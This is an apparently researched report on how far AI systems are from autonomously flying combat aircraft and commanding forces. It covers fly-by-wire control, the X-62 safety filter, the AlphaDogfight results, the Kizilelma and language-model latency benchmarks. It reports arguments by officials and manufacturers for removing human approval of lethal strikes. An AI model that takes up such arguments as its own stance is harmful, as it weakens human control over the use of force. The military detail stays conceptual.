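# How far AI is from flying and commanding combat forces on its own

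## What an autonomous combat system has to do

An autonomous combat system is a machine, or a group of machines running common software, that carries out a military task without a person steering it. The term covers a missile that homes in on enemy radars by itself, a jet that dogfights under computer control, and software (so far mostly in simulations and games) that directs a whole formation of aircraft or ships. People often have different kinds of system in mind when they argue about how close the technology is, and the official vocabulary does little to clear this up. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that even specialists have no settled meaning for "autonomous weapons". It is easier to start with the work that a pilot and a commander do, which falls into three layers.

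### The three layers

The lowest layer is control, which means keeping the vehicle in the air and pointing it where the pilot wants it to go. In a modern fighter, no human does this directly. *Development of an Active Fly-by-Wire Flight Control System* (Anderson) describes the system that General Dynamics built for the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16. The designers gave up some of the airframe's natural ability to return to steady flight after a disturbance, and the pilot's stick sent electrical signals to a control system instead of moving the control surfaces mechanically. The X-29, a research jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, went further. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), its computers sensed the aircraft's attitude and speed and sent up to 40 commands each second to the control surfaces. Christian Gelzer, chief historian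 at the NASA centre that tested it, told CNN that the aircraft was "unflyable" without its computer. The X-29 was still not autonomous, because a pilot decided where it went.

The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests computer pilots, has the same division of labour. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, trace how a command travels through it. Their software issues two numbers, a roll rate and a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity). Lower layers of software then work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Above those layers the team placed a safety filter, which mixes two commands:

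command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and it sets λ from the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. λ is near 0 when the aircraft would stay far from every limit, and 1 when it would just reach one. In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test points with the filter, and in some of them tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft within the limits each time, apart from overshoots of a fraction of a g. The design allows an AI program to replace the human pilot, but it doesn't include any method for winning a fight.

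The second layer is tactics, which means choosing manoeuvres and shots to beat an opponent. How quickly a pilot must choose depends on the distance to the opponent. In combat within visual range, known as dogfighting, pilots have fractions of a second to react. The US defence research agency DARPA chose this kind of combat for its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between computer pilots in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry named PHANG-MAN, in which one part of the program issued control commands 50 times a second and another chose between three fighting styles 10 times a second. An engagement lasted up to 300 seconds, so the program made up to 3,000 tactical choices in each one. The simulated gun worked only between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of the nose, inside a cone two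 degrees wide. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, an opponent crosses the full depth of that zone in two and a half seconds.

A loop this fast leaves little room for error. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about a millionth, probably because of rounding. The difference compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss.

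Beyond visual range, an aircraft can find its opponent only with sensors, and it fights with missiles. Missiles take time to arrive, so making a decision every few seconds may be fast enough. But each decision relies on poorer information, and careless use of radar gives away the aircraft's own position. A system that does well in dogfights will not automatically do well at this range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) urged researchers to emphasize these longer-range scenarios more.

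Command, the third layer, means directing many units over hours or days. Researchers have built small versions of it. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "commander" program for simulated air combat. For each aircraft, it uses information about the two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft to choose which of three lower-level programs will do the flying. A human commander also has to consider fuel, repairs, reserves and what the enemy may do tomorrow. Most of those decisions allow minutes or hours, but some must be made faster. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a separate provision for systems that defend bases and crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which a human may be too slow to pick targets one at a time.

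### The four kinds of system

Four kinds of software turn up in discussions of machine combat, often all under the name of AI.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | How people make it | Layer it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Selected facts, such as distance and altitude | An action from a fixed set | Experts explain what they would do and programmers write it down as rules | Any layer, in situations that its authors foresaw |
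| Learned controller | Numbers from sensors or a simulator | Control commands, many times a second | Trial and error in simulation, with a score for good results | Control and close-range tactics |
| Language model | Text and images | Text | Training mainly on very large collections of text and images | Advice and planning for command |
| Language-model agent | Text, plus the results of its own earlier steps | Calls to tools, computer code, orders | Developers connect a language model to software or a machine | Command, and perhaps slower tactics |

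The built-in opponent in a strategy game is a scripted bot, and so, traditionally, are the simulated enemies that fighter pilots train against. According to Gorton and colleagues, developers build these enemies by interviewing experts, turning the answers into a conceptual model, and programming the model as a set of rules. The work is slow, and knowledge gets lost at each step. The resulting opponents are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand to give trainees a useful fight. In aircraft systems, though, predictability can be an advantage. Pope and colleagues observe that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service still follow fixed rules, which they attribute to a general lack of trust in AI.

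A learned controller is a neural network, a large grid of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Its makers choose what to reward rather than writing the behaviour themselves. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error over many simulated attempts, then finds behaviour that scores well. The reasons for any one action stay implicit in the network, as Gorton and colleagues note, so an engineer cannot read them directly as he could read a rule.

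When most people say AI, they now mean language models such as Claude or GPT. A chatbot is a language model with a chat window. A language model can discuss interception geometry or draft an operations order because people have written a great deal about both. But it composes its answer piece by piece, which normally takes far longer than the 20 milliseconds between PHANG-MAN's commands. Connecting the model to tools makes it an agent, which can act in repeated steps towards a goal. The third layer includes the work that the company Scale AI, quoted by Just Security, calls "agentic warfare", in which agents would digest incoming data, propose courses of action to commanders, and plan and carry out sequences of steps.

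### One order, four ways of carrying it out

Suppose that an aircraft receives the order to intercept another one by getting behind its tail, a manoeuvre that pilots call a stern conversion.

Gorton and colleagues reproduce a scripted version as a behaviour tree, which the program repeatedly runs through from the top. Three branches run at the same time. One matches the target's speed, another matches its altitude, and the third steers. The steering branch is a series of subgoals that the aircraft must reach in order before it may make the final turn in behind the target. At some points in the tree, the program tries alternatives from left to right until one succeeds, while at others it works through a list of steps and stops at the first failure. If the target does something unusual, the result depends on whether a programmer anticipated it and added a branch.

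One of PHANG-MAN's three fighting styles has nearly the same aim but no list of subgoals. It receives the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and outputs settings for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. In training, the reward was highest when the aircraft pointed straight at its opponent from directly behind, and the program lost points for letting the opponent do the same to it. The designers took this goal from fighter pilots, who use the term "control zone" for an area behind an aircraft's tail where the aircraft in front cannot shake off a pursuer. Both systems therefore draw on human expertise, which specifies the steps in the tree and the reward in the learned controller.

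A language model would take a written report of the target's position, course and altitude and return a sentence, perhaps a recommended heading. The aircraft wouldn't respond until a person or another program acted on that sentence. A language-model agent could also query the radar, calculate the meeting point, send a waypoint to the autopilot, wait, and check again. That might work well while the target flies straight, since the autopilot does the flying and the agent only has to revise the plan occasionally. Once the target starts to turn hard, the agent has to hand over to a faster system.

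### Why existing machines do not settle the question

Autonomous combat still needs substantial technical work, not just permission to operate, even though aircraft have flown themselves for decades. An autopilot handles only the control layer, following a route that someone else chose. Automatic ground-collision avoidance can take control of an F-16 from its pilot, roll the wings level and pull up, but it only has to avoid terrain, which does not move.

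The newest American programme, for collaborative combat aircraft, separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy in its contracts. These aircraft are uncrewed, fighter-like and meant to fly missions alongside crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) describes flight autonomy as covering take-off, keeping to a path and landing, and mission autonomy as turning a pilot's basic directions into complex action. In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A, for more than four hours. An operator on the ground gave the commands, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, reported that the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy". The flight is good evidence that the software can follow instructions, but we can infer little from it about what the aircraft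 would do against an enemy trying to shoot it down.

Cruise missiles fly long distances and hit targets with nobody aboard, but people choose the target before launch, and the missile doesn't have to return. A remotely piloted drone has a pilot on the ground who still makes the tactical decisions, so its successes mostly reflect human skill.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much a machine decides depends partly on its technical ability and partly on what people let it do. Under remote control, an operator who is not on board steers the vehicle. In semi-autonomous flight, the machine steers itself while a person gives it tasks and picks its targets, as in the YFQ-42A test. Under autonomy with human authorisation, the machine can search, track and manoeuvre for a shot by itself, but a person has to approve each use of a weapon. Under autonomy without authorisation, the system selects and attacks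 targets on its own once someone has switched it on.

The Department of Defense instead classifies weapons by who selects the target, in a directive that a White House memorandum ordered it to update within 90 days. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes fire-and-forget homing missiles if the crew uses them in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the chosen target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and if it is "operator-supervised", a person watches and can stop it. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. A weapon ordered to shoot down four particular jets is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to shoot down any jet of that model is autonomous, even if the flying is exactly the same.

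The same machine can also move between classes without a hardware change. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator supervising. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Some analysts concluded from the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya that the drone had attacked without a link to an operator, but its manufacturer rejects that description.

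Autonomy is not a measure of skill. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters on its own, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But it attacked only one kind of target, which could be located by its transmissions. PHANG-MAN used far better tactics but never had a real weapon.

### What counts as effective

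Forecasts about machine combat need to define success as well as the degree of autonomy. Here, a system is effective if it achieves its mission against an opponent who adapts, with acceptable losses and no human flying it.

The adapting opponent is the hardest part of this to test. The Department of Defense requires weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none, but five short fights gave the pilot little time to look for a weakness, and the simulator supplied both aircraft's positions without sensor noise. A real enemy would have weeks between encounters and could jam, hide or send decoys.

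How much loss is acceptable depends on what the aircraft costs, what the mission is worth and whether anyone is aboard. An aircraft that avoids every risk by always turning back does not meet the standard, because it achieves nothing. The same directive states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

A combat aircraft can count as autonomous even if a person sets its objective, draws its boundaries and approves each shot, but not if someone has to steer it or tell it when to turn. Similarly, a fleet can count as autonomous if a commander states the aim and the limits but does not place each ship.

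Even the most advanced test aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, has faced only part of this. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a simulator for training computer pilots, reports that the X-62 did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, or any mission other than air-to-air combat. An aircraft could fly very well in such tests and still lose its first real engagement because it never found the enemy.

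## Four views on how soon machines will fight on their own

People who disagree about how soon machines will fight on their own are often arguing about two different questions. The first is how soon aircraft with purpose-built software will fight without human help. Some analysts and manufacturers expect this before long, while others expect these aircraft to spend decades as wingmen to human pilots. The second is whether general-purpose language models could do the work. Some researchers think these models are learning to run machines by themselves, while others think they will never be suited to combat. Several of the people who hold these views also sell the aircraft or the models.

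### Fully autonomous air combat is close

Those who expect autonomy soon begin by arguing that software has largely mastered flying. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, secretary of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, sat in the X-62 while its software fought a human-piloted F-16. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* reports that the two aircraft flew within 1,000 feet of each other at more than 550 miles per hour, and that Kendall came away willing to trust the software to decide when to launch weapons. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that he told a roundtable two years later that the software was already at least as good as the Air Force's best pilots at this kind of flying and would beat a tired or inexperienced one. Kendall was judging as a passenger in a practice fight with a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, though few people in his position have had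 that experience.

In late November 2025 the Kizilelma, a jet-powered uncrewed fighter made by the Turkish company Baykar, shot down a target aircraft with a missile guided by the fighter's own radar. *Not today, but soon* (2026), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, treats that shot and a similar Australian one as signs that the transition is well under way. In the article's view, the remaining step is to combine the flying and the shooting.

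Baykar announced in *Bayraktar KIZILELMA Performs Formation Flight Using Smart Fleet Autonomy* (2025) that two Kizilelma prototypes had flown in close formation and patrolled a set route. It said that fleets of the aircraft would in future patrol and carry out interceptions autonomously to secure designated airspace. The Strategist suggests that this could mean free-fire zones, where anything in the air is a permitted target. If so, the software's task would be much easier, because it wouldn't have to tell an enemy from an airliner or a friend.

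Selcuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman, makes an economic case for autonomous fighters in Anadolu Agency's *Baykar chair says unmanned fighter jet KIZILELMA to transform combat aviation*. He says a fighter pilot takes perhaps ten years to train and about 90 per cent of fighter flights are for training, so an air force with ten aircraft in effect has one left to fight with. Software, once it works, can be copied to every aircraft at once. He compares the change to the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, after which contests between people and computers stopped making sense. But chess is easier than air combat in that both players can see the whole board and neither can jam the other. Bayraktar still says autonomous fighters will take "a long time" to become an option for air forces, and he estimates that it will take about 30 years to replace crewed fighters.

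Kendall makes a more urgent argument, based on competition. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in December 2023, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that a person could watch over the software but thought anyone who tried to intervene would be too slow. That is plausible in a dogfight but less so for a long-range missile shot, where a person may have several seconds or longer to approve a launch.

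He also doubts that every country will insist on human approval. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations*, an article from the years of the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, he said that the United States would keep human control of lethal weapons but that its adversaries might not. Breaking Defense (2024) identifies China as his main concern. An air force that faced such an opponent would have to cut its own delays or accept the losses they caused. His views rest on a historical pattern he described to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which machines take over a job once people can build ones that do it better than they can.

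The evidence so far does not fully support the conclusion. The missile tests took place under controlled conditions, and according to The Strategist, a crew member in one of the accompanying F-16s most likely authorised the Kizilelma's shot. In November 2026 Baykar announced that the first three aircraft had entered the Turkish inventory. Newdick (2026), in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*, still found it unclear to what extent they could independently detect, identify, track and engage an enemy.

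### Uncrewed aircraft will long remain wingmen

In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) bases much of his case on the fact that air forces are still buying crewed aircraft. Moscioni, who joined the US Navy as a pilot and wrote the paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that officials had declared the end of the crewed fighter before, but in March 2025 the US Air Force chose a crewed design, the F-47, as its next fighter. Photographs of China's two newest combat aircraft also appear to show cockpits. Moscioni recommends that the United States keep fostering crewed aviation through the end of the century.

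French plans are similar. According to Dassault Aviation's *Evolve and innovate*, AI will "further assist the pilot" of the Rafale fighter, whose next version should remain capable beyond 2060. The company is also developing a stealthy combat drone for service by 2033. Dassault's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* describes the drone as complementary to the Rafale and as having a "man-in-the-loop". Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, has stressed that people must control and monitor the AI in both aircraft.

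Purchases like these are good evidence of what air forces expect, but weaker evidence of what software will be able to do. Dassault and Baykar both have a commercial interest in the question, since Dassault sells a crewed fighter and Baykar an uncrewed one. An air force that buys an aircraft with a cockpit may also still fly it without a pilot. Moscioni himself notes that the B-21, the new American bomber, can fly with or without a crew.

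The wingman view also rests on a division of labour, which DARPA states most clearly in a passage Moscioni quotes. A human may set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. The US Air Force wants at least 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft to accompany 300 F-47s and 200 F-35s, two for each crewed fighter. In January 2026 Dassault led a $200 million funding round for Harmattan AI, a French start-up, as part of a partnership that Janes describes as a push for "controlled autonomy". The two companies have since tested the idea. *Dassault, Harmattan AI fly new EW collaborative UAV for Rafale* (Jennings, 2026) describes a flight in which a Rafale controlled a drone that located a radar several dozen kilometres away and sent the radar's position to the fighter.

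Such a team works only if the pilot trusts the drone beside him not to hit him and to attack the right aircraft. Moscioni thinks developers still have to earn this trust, and he cites Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, who has said that AI can do "unexpected things" in flight. But when Moscioni lists hallucination and latency among the faults, he relies on surveys of language and vision-language models. The software that flew Kendall was a different kind of system, trained by reinforcement learning, and may be less prone to both.

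His criticism of the AlphaDogfight Trials is also mixed. Both sides flew the same type of aircraft, so the program that beat a human instructor might not win when the aircraft differ. Moscioni also objects that the human wore a virtual-reality headset and felt no g-forces. The lack of g-forces probably helped the human, because they wear down a pilot but not software.

Arun Dawson of King's College London argues in an essay on TechCentral that machine learning still struggles with the ambiguity and creativity of war. Tyres laid on top of an aircraft can defeat computer vision, and training a system for the full range of combat situations is a huge task. He quotes one air force commander who thinks robot warfare is centuries away.

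Ethics would be a reason to keep people involved even if the software were excellent. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Fortune (2024), objects to handing life-and-death decisions to "sensors and software". Kendall partly accepted this objection at the time, saying that humans would always oversee the system when it used weapons.

### Language models are closing the gap themselves

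In 2026 researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs tested language-model agents on a small version of the problem, making a hobby-sized drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks: reconstructing the space from video, locating the drone within it, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and keeping the person in view. It compared 15 models from three developers with a baseline set by its staff working with coding agents.

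Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that engineers already have algorithms for each of these sub-tasks. The model has to understand the problem, find suitable methods, adapt them to its drone and make them work together in flight. Like a human engineer, a model that takes several seconds to answer could still write a program that reacts in milliseconds.

Anthropic then points out that newer models get further on every sub-task, and that by mid-2026 the best fell short of the baseline on only one. Since the whole job fails if any part fails, Anthropic expects success to look sudden once models can do the last part, even though progress has been gradual. It compares this to programming, where people at first approved nearly every action an agent took and within months were letting agents carry out long tasks with little intervention.

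Anthropic makes some of the tested models, including the best performer, so it has an interest in the result. Andon Labs consulted Anthropic on the benchmark's design, but it ran the tests and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark.

Anthropic doesn't present these results as a forecast about air combat. Applying them to air combat requires assuming that the same progress will continue with faster vehicles, poorer information and an opponent who is trying to win. The tests used slow drones, few people and a single office floor plan. Average performance also trailed the best runs by about six months, and in combat the average matters more than the best run. Still, military researchers are looking at language models too. Moscioni counts them among the technologies behind collaborative combat aircraft, and he cites a 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers that proposes a framework based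 on language models for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fight together.

### Language models are the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks text captures only a small part of what an animal learns about the physical world by watching it and acting in it. He concludes that a system trained mainly on text has no dependable model of how things move or what its own actions will cause, so it can't plan by comparing imagined outcomes.

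He has added a short calculation about errors. Suppose that each piece of text has a probability e of taking the answer outside the range of acceptable ones, and that the answer is n pieces long. Then:

probability that the whole answer stays acceptable = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, the chance of having made no error is about 37 per cent after 1,000 pieces and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. An agent that tests its code in a simulator, or checks a predicted position against the radar, can recover, so the calculation applies far more to an unaided chatbot than to an agent with tools. LeCun's argument is about intelligence in general, and any conclusion about combat is an inference from it.

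Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, found a more specific weakness, which they call strategic drift, in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Over thousands of steps, the model focuses increasingly on whatever has just happened nearby and loses track of its overall plan. An earlier agent running on GPT-3.5 won 8.3 per cent of its games against the built-in opponent at level six, which the paper equates with the upper part of the silver league, the second lowest in the game.

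Wu and Hu partly remedied the drift by giving their agent a memory of winning games. With the small model GPT-4o mini, it won 12 of 40 games at level six. But the remembered games came from a scripted bot. When Wu and Hu switched off the language model's own proposals and left only the memory, the agent still won 7 of 40 games at level six, and at the easier level five it won 24 instead of 27. The scripted bot's stored play therefore accounted for many of the wins, which supports the sceptics' view. But the tests, which first appeared at a 2025 workshop, used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, and these results can't show whether the newer ones drift as badly.

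### Which views can be true together

Someone can believe that fully autonomous air combat is close and also that language models are the wrong tool for it. Bayraktar comes close to this view. When he predicted that crewed fighters would be replaced, he also said that a computer that speaks "doesn't understand anything". A learned controller can win a dogfight without any training on language, so the weakness of language models at StarCraft is not evidence against such controllers.

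Uncrewed aircraft could become autonomous soon and still serve as wingmen, at least for a while. The Strategist expects them to commonly work with crewed fighters acting as their command posts, even in air forces that allow full autonomy. Turkey plans to fly the Kizilelma alongside its own crewed fighter, the Kaan. An aircraft able to fight alone might still spend its whole career under a human commander because its owners prefer this. The disagreement is about how long the arrangement will last. Bayraktar expects crewed fighters to last about 30 more years, and Moscioni wants them to outlast the century.

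LeCun's and Anthropic's views are harder to reconcile, but they disagree less if a language model can hand over the flying to other software. LeCun could be right that the model has a poor grasp of physics, while Anthropic could be right that it can assemble software that handles the physics. They would still disagree about any task in which the model itself has to understand a changing fight and make the plan.

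### The questions that divide them

1. Does a language model have to fly the aircraft directly, or can it delegate? Delegation would get round the model's slowness, but the model would still have to notice when the faster controller was failing and correct it in time.

2. Does success in simulation carry over to real fights? Learned pilots have made part of the journey. In the X-62's first dogfights against a crewed F-16, according to Moscioni, the safety pilots never had to take the controls. But ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. An enemy would try to create exactly those conditions.

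3. Can a machine learn to command? A simulated dogfight is over in minutes, and a program can practise it millions of times. A real campaign lasts for weeks, happens once and changes as the enemy learns. Reinforcement learning has produced excellent StarCraft players, but Wu and Hu describe the computing cost as prohibitive and the ability to generalise as limited. If command turns out to be much harder to learn than flying, individual aircraft may fight autonomously long before fleets do.

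4. How much reliability is enough? Kendall's test is a comparison with people. He would let the software decide once it chooses targets better than a person at his best, provided that its users can be confident of that. Confidence takes a great deal of testing. Baykar reports about 600 test and training flights for the Kizilelma. Even if all 600 had been independent trials of the same combat task without a single failure, they would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in 200. A cheap drone over open sea might be acceptable at that rate, while one flying a few metres from a crewed fighter would not.

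5. Will people give permission? American policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force, as Breaking Defense points out, so the restraint is partly a matter of choice. Dawson describes it as an unwritten policy of "no first use" among the United States and its allies, which a war against a less restrained enemy could wear away. Jamming adds to the pressure. Once an enemy cuts the link to a drone, nobody can approve its shots, and the designers must either put a pilot back on board or let the aircraft decide. Dawson thinks that the next war may make that choice for them.

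## Can a language model fly an aircraft itself?

Flying an aircraft directly is the hardest way to use a language model, and tests so far suggest that it would fail in combat. Leading models need a second or more to choose even a simple action, and many times longer if they reason first. On some control tasks they choose badly even when the machine stops and waits for them, so faster computers alone would not solve the problem. They do better when an autopilot keeps the aircraft steady and the target stays still.

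### Why language models are slow

A language model handles each request in two stages, which *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a suite for measuring the speed of such systems, calls prefill and decode. In prefill the model processes the whole input at once. In decode it produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. The latency, meaning the time between observing a situation and acting on it, is then roughly:

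latency = network delay + time to process the input + (number of tokens × time per token)

Suppose a model produces 100 tokens a second. A 30-token command takes 0.3 seconds to write. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the command arrives 20 seconds later.

Running several copies of the model in parallel would not remove the delay. Ten copies, each with a latency of 3.3 seconds and started a third of a second after the last, could together deliver three commands a second. But every command would still be based on information that was 3.3 seconds old.

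*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives rough response times from Anthropic's own tests. Without reasoning, replies usually took 2 to 8 seconds for text and 5 to 15 seconds if the input included an image or two. With reasoning set to high, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. These figures come from logs on shared computers, and short replies can be quicker. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), the median delay ranged from 0.26 seconds for a small model on a local graphics processor to 1.74 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the internet.

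### Robots with the clock stopped

Berman and colleagues also measured how well models control a machine when response speed doesn't matter. In what they call direct control, the model itself sets the forces or motor torques at every step. For balance tasks, they paused the simulator while the model composed each reply, because many of the tests would otherwise have failed simply from late commands. The scores therefore show roughly what today's models could do if they answered instantly.

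The results were mostly poor. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball game, in which the model had to keep a ball in the air with flippers, so that no model could have seen it in training. Every model did badly at it under direct control. Claude Opus 4.6 could balance a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints but could not make it stand up from the floor. No model ever got a 29-joint humanoid to its feet.

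Models also did poorly at controlling a robot arm, and time pressure can't explain this because the arm does not fall over while it waits. The models had to use camera images and gripper commands to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of its attempts, and many models completed none. Newer models got further before failing, and often reached or touched the right object.

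More reasoning mostly made little difference, even in tests where it took no simulated time. GPT-5.4 did better with it on the leg tasks, but some newer Claude models did slightly worse on the simple tasks with a larger reasoning budget. Berman and colleagues suspect that these models over-engineered simple problems. Extra reasoning is the usual way to get better answers from a language model, but in an aircraft it would add delay without a dependable gain.

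The speed gap itself is large. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, or 83 hertz (Hz), and the models managed about 0.2 to 0.4 Hz without reasoning:

83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208 and 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415

Models would have to become roughly 200 to 400 times faster, which would mean halving their latency eight or nine times.

### How many decisions an aircraft needs

The 83 Hz figure is for a robot that falls over without correction. An aircraft with a working autopilot stays in the air by itself, and in cruise it may need a new heading or altitude only every few minutes. Even in the X-62, a language model would have to supply only the pilot's roll-rate and load-factor commands.

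Combat still requires a much higher rate than 0.3 Hz. PHANG-MAN, the AlphaDogfight entry, chose between its fighting styles 10 times a second, about 33 times as often. Halving the latency five times would nearly close that gap. Matching a person's simple reaction time, about a quarter of a second, would take fewer than four halvings.

At 0.3 Hz, a model makes a decision every 3.3 seconds. A jet flying at 300 metres per second covers about a kilometre in that time. In empty sky the distance is harmless, because the autopilot holds the course. The danger comes from what an opponent does in the meantime. If he begins a 5 g turn just after the model's last observation, his distance from the straight path that the model expected grows with the square of the delay:

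distance off the expected path ≈ ½ × acceleration × time²

After 3.3 seconds, the target is about 270 metres from the position the model predicted. After a quarter of a second, it is only 1.5 metres away. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials hit inside a cone about 32 metres across at its far end, so a shot based on the older observation would miss. Because the error grows with the square of the latency, each halving of latency cuts it to a quarter. A few halvings would therefore help a great deal, even if the model were still much slower than a learned controller.

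None of the tests described here includes missiles or radar, so they say little about the slower decisions of combat beyond visual range.

### One attempt with a simulated Cessna

The closest public test of whether a language model can fly an aircraft is informal. *Claude Takes the Controls*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to have Claude fly a Cessna 172, a small and forgiving training aircraft, in the flight simulator X-Plane 12. Claude wrote Python code to work the controls and rewrote it during the flight. It crashed, tried again with better code, and eventually held a stable cruise and approached a landing. According to the post, the main difficulties were keeping the aircraft stable and the lag between receiving simulator data and adjusting the controls.

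This was a single trial, with no success rate and no human or conventional autopilot for comparison. The code did part of the flying, so the model's control wasn't entirely direct. Code also had a role in Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, in which models wrote the software for an indoor drone. The trial does show that a general-purpose model with no special training in flying can get a light aircraft into steady flight, given several attempts and a simulator in which crashes do no damage.

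### Predicting where an aircraft will go

A pilot has to know where the aircraft will be a moment from now, and this skill is easier to test than flying itself. For *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded about 38 hours of real flying in two types of light aircraft, mostly around an airfield circuit, and cut the recordings into 708 segments. They gave 41 language models the aircraft's recent track and asked each model to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude. They compared the models with conventional forecasting programs, which are built only to extend a series of measurements.

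The best conventional forecaster, FlightPatchNet, had a mean absolute error (the average size of its mistakes) of 7.01. The paper gives this as a single number without a unit, although the predictions cover both position and attitude. The abstract gives the language models' error as 11 to 14, which fits a follow-up comparison that tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with different kinds of prompt. In the main results, though, Qwen3-32B scored 9.54. The language models' error was therefore about 36 per cent higher than FlightPatchNet's at best, and 60 to 95 per cent higher in the follow-up.

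The language models' errors also grew when the flying became harder. In cruise and descent, all the systems had errors between 7 and 10. In climb and approach, where speed, height and configuration change together, the language models' error rose above 13 while FlightPatchNet's stayed below 8. A dogfight involves much harder manoeuvres than a climb in a light aircraft, and the fastest aircraft in the recordings flew at about 106 knots (55 metres per second).

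Prompting helped somewhat. Worked examples cut GPT-4o's error by 1.19, and when the models were asked to reason through the physics, about a quarter fewer predictions broke safety limits.

*PilotBench* is weak evidence about current models because its published results cover models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. It also tests a single prediction, whereas a pilot sees the result of each control input and can correct a small mistake with the next one. An error of 9.54 might be tolerable if the system corrects itself ten times a second but dangerous if it does so only every three seconds.

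### A game that does not wait

Most tests of AI agents pause while the model decides, as *System1-Arena* (2026) points out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested models in a shooting game they built that keeps running during those decisions. Characters collect coins, avoid gun turrets and in some levels fight each other. Each model controlled one character, receiving a picture from the character's viewpoint and a text description of the game, and replied with settings for moving, turning, firing and jumping. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off for all the models.

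The five main models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B. Each played a version that waited for every reply and two live versions. One live version advanced every 250 milliseconds, close to human reaction time, and the other every 40 milliseconds, a common rate in robotics. If a new command wasn't ready, the character did nothing.

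Wang and colleagues later added two medium-sized open models and their own scripted bot. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 runs, for a level with one character and a level where four characters must cooperate.

| Player | Median delay (seconds) | Alone, game waits | Alone, 250 ms | Alone, 40 ms | Team, game waits | Team, 250 ms | Team, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
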